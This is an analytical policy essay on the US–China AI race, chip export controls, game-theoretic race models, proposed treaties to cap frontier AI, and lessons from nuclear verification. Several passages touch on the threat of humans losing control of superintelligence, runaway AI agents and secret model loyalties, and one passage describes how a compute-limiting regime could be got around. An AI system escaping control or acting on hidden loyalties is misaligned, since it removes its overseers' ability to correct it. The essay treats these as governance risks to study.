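President Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in September 2026 that the United States must beat China at AI, and dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. On 20 November, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump and Xi had just agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

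On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development instead. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question he was answering mentioned calls for a slowdown and Dario Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security. Guo may therefore have been objecting to the accusation as much as to the idea of slowing down.

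An editorial in the same state-backed newspaper more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that he wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls while development slows. Chinese officials have little reason to welcome a slowdown designed to keep their country behind the United States.

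Yet Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI. At a summit in Washington that month, President Xi Jinping said AI's development must always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China's cyberspace regulator has raised the same concern in a published safety framework. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, since neither side gains by looking frightened in front of the other.

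### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research institute Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, then measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score.

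That figure predates the most powerful models of 2026, so the gap may have changed. It covers only models that outsiders can test, which leaves out any that companies in either country keep private. It also doesn't predict how long Chinese companies would need to catch up if American companies stopped. When AI is improving faster, a seven-month gap means a larger difference in ability.

The gap in models is also a poor measure of the gap in chips or military strength. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, though he was defending restrictions on chip sales when he said so. A country short of chips might match its rival's best model but be unable to run as many copies, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing research or attacking computer networks. But an army that uses a slightly weaker model well could be more dangerous than one that has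 a better model and doesn't use it.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2024 that the controls were meant to stop China from buying such chips or making ones "critical for military advantage". But Chinese companies could still rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had added about as much data-centre capacity in a few years as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of this growth to Chinese companies.

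On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule aimed at this kind of remote access. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies and customers who train models on their behalf. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports how it uses the chips.

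The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. This is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 20 trillion trillion operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than two years to do that many. A Chinese company that rents less than the threshold therefore can't train a frontier model on those chips in a useful time, although it could run existing models.

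The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power fell outside its authority because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It also supported a bill to extend that authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Export controls can make restraint easier for the leader in an AI race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. If Chinese developers have less computing power, American companies can delay a dangerous model for longer before anyone overtakes them. Amodei can therefore ask for both a slowdown and tighter controls without contradicting himself. But the controls don't require American companies to use the extra time for safety, and some will prefer to get further ahead.

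The controls also deepen distrust in the way Jervis described. American officials present them as a defensive measure against military AI, but the same chips can train medical models, so Chinese officials can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, as they try to build a domestic supply. If they succeed, the United States will have less influence over Chinese AI, and relations may be worse than if it had never imposed the controls.

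### What models of international races find

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's score is still its capability minus its level of safety, but a state with score *k* now beats a rival with score *j* with probability

e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*)).

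The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part in research and the weaker state often wins. As *m* grows, the stronger state becomes certain to win.

If neither state knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(2η*D*), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is again the highest possible capability, η is the enmity between the states and *D* rises towards 1 as the race becomes more decisive. With µ and η both equal to 1, the formula gives these results:

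| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a state ahead by 0.2 wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% |
| 10 | 88% | 42% |
| Stronger state always wins | 100% | 50% |

The bottom row matches the 50% that Armstrong and colleagues' model gives for two equally hostile teams. Luck makes the race safer because a state gains less from cutting corners when the outcome is partly random.

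Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare races where each state knows only its own capability with races where both states' capabilities are public. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so openness makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive.

Which case applies to AI depends largely on whether AI will soon automate AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could quickly become insurmountable, and the race would be highly decisive. If progress keeps depending on scarce chips, slow experiments and luck, governments would be safer knowing where their rivals stand. The model leaves out war, espionage and any chance to negotiate. It also assumes that a disaster is no worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy. That assumption matters most, because many people think a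 disaster would be far worse.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Abraham and colleagues, of the American research organisation RAND, derive an exact condition for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme to develop AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c* from the added danger. Each has an even chance of winning if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

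Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less.

For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and *x* is one quarter, the advantage of accelerating is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the game changes when acceleration adds 2 percentage points to the risk of one, because the expected loss then equals the advantage. Two governments that estimate the added risk at 1 point will both race, but if they estimate it at 3 points, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues think incentives will favour racing until both countries share an understanding of the danger.

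Katzke and Futerman think anyone who accepts the usual argument for racing to build superintelligence should already see that racing is dangerous. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. But a system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The system would also have to improve very fast, before rivals could catch up or intervene. That would leave little time to work out how to control it, so the country that won the race could easily be destroyed by its own system.

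In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if a country thinks its rival's chance of holding back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even imperfect verification could sustain restraint. However, the 11% depends on the payoffs they chose, and a government that expected to keep control of its system would choose very different ones.

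Another of their examples shows why a government might race to build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse their decision, even though superintelligence would be no safer.

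In both models, the two countries are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from losing control, *C*, on the same scale. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing for safety has none. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries raced or both paused.

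| | Equal rivals | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | *C* above 1.6 | Always | *C* above 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the other races | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 1.4 | *C* above 16.4 |

If *C* is 3, equal rivals are in an assurance game and will both pause if they trust each other. But a state with a strong lead will pause regardless, and the laggard will then race, because overtaking a cautious leader is its only real chance of winning. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make it easier for the United States to pause and harder for China. If *C* rises to 5, the laggard pauses as well.

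Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind made more unsafe choices, though a high risk of personal loss made people more careful. Participants in a laboratory game have much less at stake than a government does. Some rivalries are also less dangerous in theory. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. *The IAEA Solution* suggests that the leader could share other discoveries if the laggard agrees to leave the dangerous technology alone, but when pre-eminence is very valuable, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

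The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is unrealistically attractive because it removes all risk and a country that pauses can still win. Two members of the team also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The team argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, but one of its examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A president who calls an AI takeover a hoax presumably puts *C* close to zero. If he means it, both countries could behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma even when the best scientific estimate of the risk puts them in an assurance game.

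### The case for a democratic lead

Some people who take the danger seriously still want the United States to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance, so he wants democracies to have it before China's government does. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". On this view, a lead leaves time for safety work and prevents a different catastrophe, in which a dictatorship gains permanent power. Slowing down alone would give up both benefits. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, similarly warned in 2025 that a ban on superintelligence in one country would give China an enormous advantage. He noted that Alibaba was already investing more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

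Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race to superintelligence. The few officials or executives who controlled it could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as they could a foreign army, and they would have developed it in secret and in a hurry. A lead might not leave time for safety either. If China could steal the technology, the lead would be short, and if it couldn't, it might attack before the Americans finished.

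This reply is strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects one system to decide everything, but weaker against someone who expects AI to spread through armies and economies over decades, as electricity did. If AI spreads that way, a lead brings ordinary military and economic benefits, and China would have no reason to start a war over a single project. But states would also have much less reason to hurry, because coming second would not mean permanent defeat.

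A lead also protects people only if somebody uses it for safety. The longest delay of known length that an American company announced in 2026 was Anthropic's six weeks, a small part of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured. American companies are racing one another as well as China, so a company that slowed down alone would lose its own lead before it used up the country's. A federal law that slowed them all could make several of those months available for safety work before China agreed to anything.

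## Why an international agreement is hard to reach

An American law could make better use of the American lead, but only an international agreement could stop other countries from catching up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they expect someone in another country to catch up within a couple of years. A long slowdown therefore has to cover every country able to build frontier AI. Negotiators would have to settle what to limit, who must join, who pays, how long the limits last and how a state can leave. Terms that suit one government on any of these points would harm another.

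### What to limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the 10^24 limit to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on GPT-4's scale.

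The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would take two weeks to perform 10^22 operations but four years to perform 10^24.

Like the cap Lifland proposed, this one would get looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

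For this reason the draft also bans research into better training methods, and this ban is its weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to detect. They propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. That may be manageable for the technical staff of the top AI companies, whom they estimate at around 5,000, but about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

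The AI Futures Project, the group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, would limit what AI can do. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the group's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, the United States and China set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They then pause and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

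Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else checked the results. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said this openness would help safety researchers and make it harder for a company to give its AI secret loyalties.

Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than what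 exists now. That may be true, but someone would still have to write a dispute procedure, which is the hardest part of the agreement.

The inspection procedure in MIRI's draft agreement shows how hard it is to write an effective clause. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council, and each would have a veto. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site only if the council agreed unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

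In October 2026, Kokotajlo's team proposed relying on chips that can run AI models but not train them. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while running one requires much less communication between distant chips, so engineers might be able to prevent training by restricting the connections. Customers could keep using AI, and inspectors would have less need to know what each chip was doing. The team also wants engineers to develop kits that convert existing chips so they can only run models.

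The restriction would last as long as the chips do, because a government could lift it only by replacing them. But companies already own huge numbers of ordinary chips, which an agreement would have to deal with separately. Inference also accounts for much of the computation in reinforcement learning, because a model attempts a task many times before its developer adjusts it. A company could generate the attempts on restricted chips and make the adjustments on a smaller number of ordinary ones. The restricted chips could also run AI agents that do AI research.

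| Design | Limit | Duration | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research into better methods | Unlimited | Small research projects are hard to detect |
| Plan A | A shared, rising ceiling on ability, with a pause at the level of top experts | Until about 2040, or longer if AI is still unsafe | No procedure for settling disputes |
| Inference-only chips | No training on the restricted chips | The working life of the chips | Ordinary chips can still train models |

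Who loses most depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on compute would hurt the United States most because it has the most chips. A ban on new methods might hurt Chinese companies more, since they need efficient methods to make up for having fewer chips. A ceiling on the abilities of AI systems would hold back the leader and let everyone else catch up.

### Who joins and who pays

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. An agreement between the two could therefore cover most of this computing power at first. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join in return for security and access to permitted AI, with sanctions for those that refuse.

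Getting the United States and China to sign is harder. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up the American lead in AI. Plan A's supporters think China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. According to the critical essay, Chinese leaders probably don't see it this way, since China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies. The Plan A team answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

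That answer works only if the side that is falling behind knows it. If both governments expect to win, neither will want a tie. They might still sign an agreement if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other, but Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax.

Most other countries have no frontier developer to restrain and have different worries. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 30 countries have public cloud regions offering the graphics chips used for AI. Elsewhere, governments and companies often depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. He argues that restricting these models without offering an alternative would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign suppliers and push some users towards unsupervised services.

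His objection applies to Plan A, which according to the critical essay would ban more advanced open-weight models. It applies less to a cap on training, which would leave existing models in circulation. But poorer countries would also have little say under MIRI's draft. The United States and China could amend the treaty for every member, while the others could only make recommendations, so India or France might reasonably refuse to sign.

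Checking compliance would be cheap relative to the industry it covers. Rodriguez and Cox report the Plan A team's estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Companies and their investors would lose far more than that in income. To win other countries' support, Plan A would offer them data centres on their territory, access to the best permitted AI and a share of the wealth it creates. MIRI's draft would allow much less progress, so it would leave much less to share.

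### Duration and exit

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits for as long as the danger lasts, possibly decades. They suggest lifting them only after safety researchers have spent years solving problems of this kind and experts agree that the solutions work for superintelligence. They reason that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and governments can end a long pause early if the problem proves easy.

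The Plan A team worries more that a long pause would fail. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* presents the team's argument that a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume. A longer pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team therefore thinks the parties should get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. Its plan depends on researchers making superintelligence safe in about a decade, while MIRI's researchers are relying on governments to keep a promise for decades.

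Past agreements offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None sets a condition that would end the treaty entirely. Their provisions on ending mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

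Most proposals for limiting AI would let development continue once it is safe. Finke therefore looks for "relaxation conditions" that would allow the parties to raise a cap on compute step by step. He wants each condition to reflect the real level of risk, respect each state's sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked before. Governments needed no such conditions in a ban on biological weapons because they meant it to be permanent.

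These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show that relaxing the limits is safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A panel of experts would judge the risk better, but a government might not accept its conclusion. If the parties agreed to relax the limits after several years without a serious incident, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If the parties agreed to wait until they had set up a joint AI project, any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

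Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments mainly to research on the ozone layer. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast to follow that order, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the decision about lifting them. But a government that no longer wanted the limits could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

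Finke also allows a state to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free of the limits in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but builders have already finished one frontier facility in about four, so he chooses four. That notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

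MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, so that the remaining members have time to protect themselves from it. During that year the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A small country might have to accept this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry in order to leave. A government determined to leave would more likely stop cooperating at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

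Large democracies leave agreements too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and has left the Paris Agreement twice. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can usually drop a less formal agreement as easily as a predecessor made it. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether any American promise would last beyond the next election.

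If a long-standing agreement collapsed, the race could restart at a much higher speed. Kokotajlo expects the world to have ten or even a hundred times more compute by then. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement began, with each side able to disable the other's. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. The critical essay points out that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts might argue for months about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A government whose economy relied less on AI might also threaten to disable the other side's data centres in an unrelated dispute.

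Rodriguez and Cox report that the team's members put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the members also see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

### Openness and security

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that a state will accept limits only if it can check that the other side is keeping to them. But the openness this requires can also show an enemy what weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how to attack them. Agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness is enough to prove compliance without making the inspected state insecure.

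For example, suppose openness is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The United States needs at least 6 from China to be confident of catching a violation, but Chinese generals think anything above 4 would leave them vulnerable. No level satisfies both, even if both governments sincerely want the limits. A deal would become possible if better relations raised what the generals will tolerate from 4 to 7, or if a more discreet way of checking lowered what the Americans need from 6 to 3.

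Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but went on obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would help the United States attack him. He had some reason to fear this, since American intelligence agencies did use the inspections to spy on his government, and American aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. His obstruction also made it look as if he was hiding weapons.

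Data centres present the same difficulty. One building may train a frontier model, serve millions of customers and process military intelligence. An inspector who can see enough to measure the training might also learn how the company trains its models, read customers' data or copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, a rival could run the model. Knowing where all the chips are would also help an enemy to destroy them, but keeping their location secret matters less than protecting the other secrets, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide.

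MIRI's draft tells inspectors to pass on only what concerns the agreement. But it also requires the technical body that runs the inspections to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learns. This should reassure each government that nobody is hiding a violation, but also make it worry about its own secrets. Plan A largely avoids the theft of research secrets by making companies publish them. The United States would then have to give away much of the lead that its government wants to keep. Customers' data and military work would still need protection.

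Technology may reduce the conflict. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes monitoring hardware and a data centre trusted by both sides, which could check the records without revealing their contents. It estimates that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. On the invented scale, the technology would lower the 6. It could ease a government's fear that the inspectors are spies only if that government's own experts could also examine the equipment.

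### What governments have agreed so far

An agreement to limit AI would need a written text, a measurable limit, a way to check compliance and consequences for violations. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration set no limits.

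The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and no outside body could punish them for abandoning the promise. Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause and faced no penalty.

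Governments then turned towards AI's economic benefits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, although China signed it. A summit in New Delhi a year later produced another voluntary declaration. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding. However, it mainly covers human rights and democracy, lets states exempt national security, and doesn't limit how powerful AI may become.

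In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can impose rules. The panel might still help governments agree on how large the danger is, which Finke considers necessary for agreeing on when to lift limits. But in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected central control and global governance of AI.

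The two governments that matter most have also talked directly. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised to keep humans involved in major military decisions. This promise is broader than the nuclear pledge but vaguer, since an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is still involved.

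| Agreement | Written? | Measurable? | Checked? | Consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Yes | Partly, by each company's own thresholds | Mostly by the companies themselves | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, and binding | No limit on AI's power | States report on themselves | Left mainly to each state |
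| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | In separate statements | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen pledge, November 2026 | Known from officials' accounts | No | No | No |

None of these agreements would stop a company from training any model it wanted. The incident channel is still useful, because officials who can call each other are less likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with openness and confidence-building, and adding limits later. Washington and Moscow took a small step before a larger one in 1963, when they agreed to set up a hotline in June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August. The hotline did not produce the treaty, because negotiators had already been working on a test ban for years. The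 American and Chinese governments have not started to negotiate a limit on frontier AI.

### The case against strict limits

People who accept that AI could be dangerous may still think strict limits would do more harm than good. If AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of all deaths, as in the earlier example, about 120 million more people would die during a 20-year halt. The halt would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than 1.5 percentage points. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% risk unacceptable, would find it easy to choose the halt, but someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should reject it. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so a very long delay could increase other risks of catastrophe.

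Plan A gives up much less. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team were "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. He also thinks that even if AI stayed at its current level, it would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. If the growth forecast is right, the objection about lost benefits has little force against Plan A. But no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so the forecast is a weak basis for a treaty.

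Strict limits would also move power from companies to governments. The two governments that decided which AI was safe could keep the best systems for themselves, and one of them is a dictatorship. One reader of the critical essay argued that the governments carrying out any plan to share power could drop the sharing, because they would gain from doing so. Scher and colleagues reply that without limits, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the two governments would give up their new powers once the danger had passed.

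The controls would reach far into ordinary life. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to the data passing through nearly all AI chips, in a world where most business and politics depends on AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that only 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer computing would come with a guarantee that companies keep no record of people's conversations. The plan would allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents, a million times as many, without that guarantee. The Plan A team replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. Negotiators should hold the team to that reply, because those changes would meet two of the strongest objections. MIRI's draft would be harder to soften because it depends on banning a field of research and monitoring the people who used to work in it.

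Finally, a failed agreement could be worse than none. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the extra compute built up during a slowdown could make a later race much faster and more dangerous. How much this matters depends on the risk without an agreement. Suppose an agreement has an even chance of holding, and the risk falls to 5% if it does. If the risk without an agreement is 10%, the agreement reduces the overall risk only if its collapse would leave the risk below 15%. If the risk without an agreement is 50%, that threshold rises to 95%.

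## How nuclear arms control is verified and what carries over to AI

Governments have worked since 1946 on ways to check that other countries keep to limits on nuclear weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the aim as a system that is very unlikely to miss a violation and gives warning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. Two systems have come closest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks material that a country could use to make a bomb, and American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's finished weapons.

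### How the IAEA tracks nuclear material

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines nuclear safeguards for ideas that might work for AI. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. Safeguards are the system of accounting and inspection run by the IAEA, which was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because producing them in a form that can explode is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Most reactors run on uranium that contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and the machines that enrich it to that level can also enrich it further for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

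Safeguards begin with a declaration. Each state lists the facilities that hold nuclear material and gives the agency their floor plans, which inspectors compare with the actual buildings. The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 108 kg, somebody may have taken the other 2 kg, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. At a large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, even a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

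The agency therefore checks the material as well as the records. Its inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Before leaving, they install cameras and fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the cameras show that nobody has touched the material, inspectors can still rely on their last count.

The IAEA's detection goals depend on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the current figures. The time limits for detection depend on the material's form.

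| Material | Significant quantity | Usual time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if unused, 3 months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

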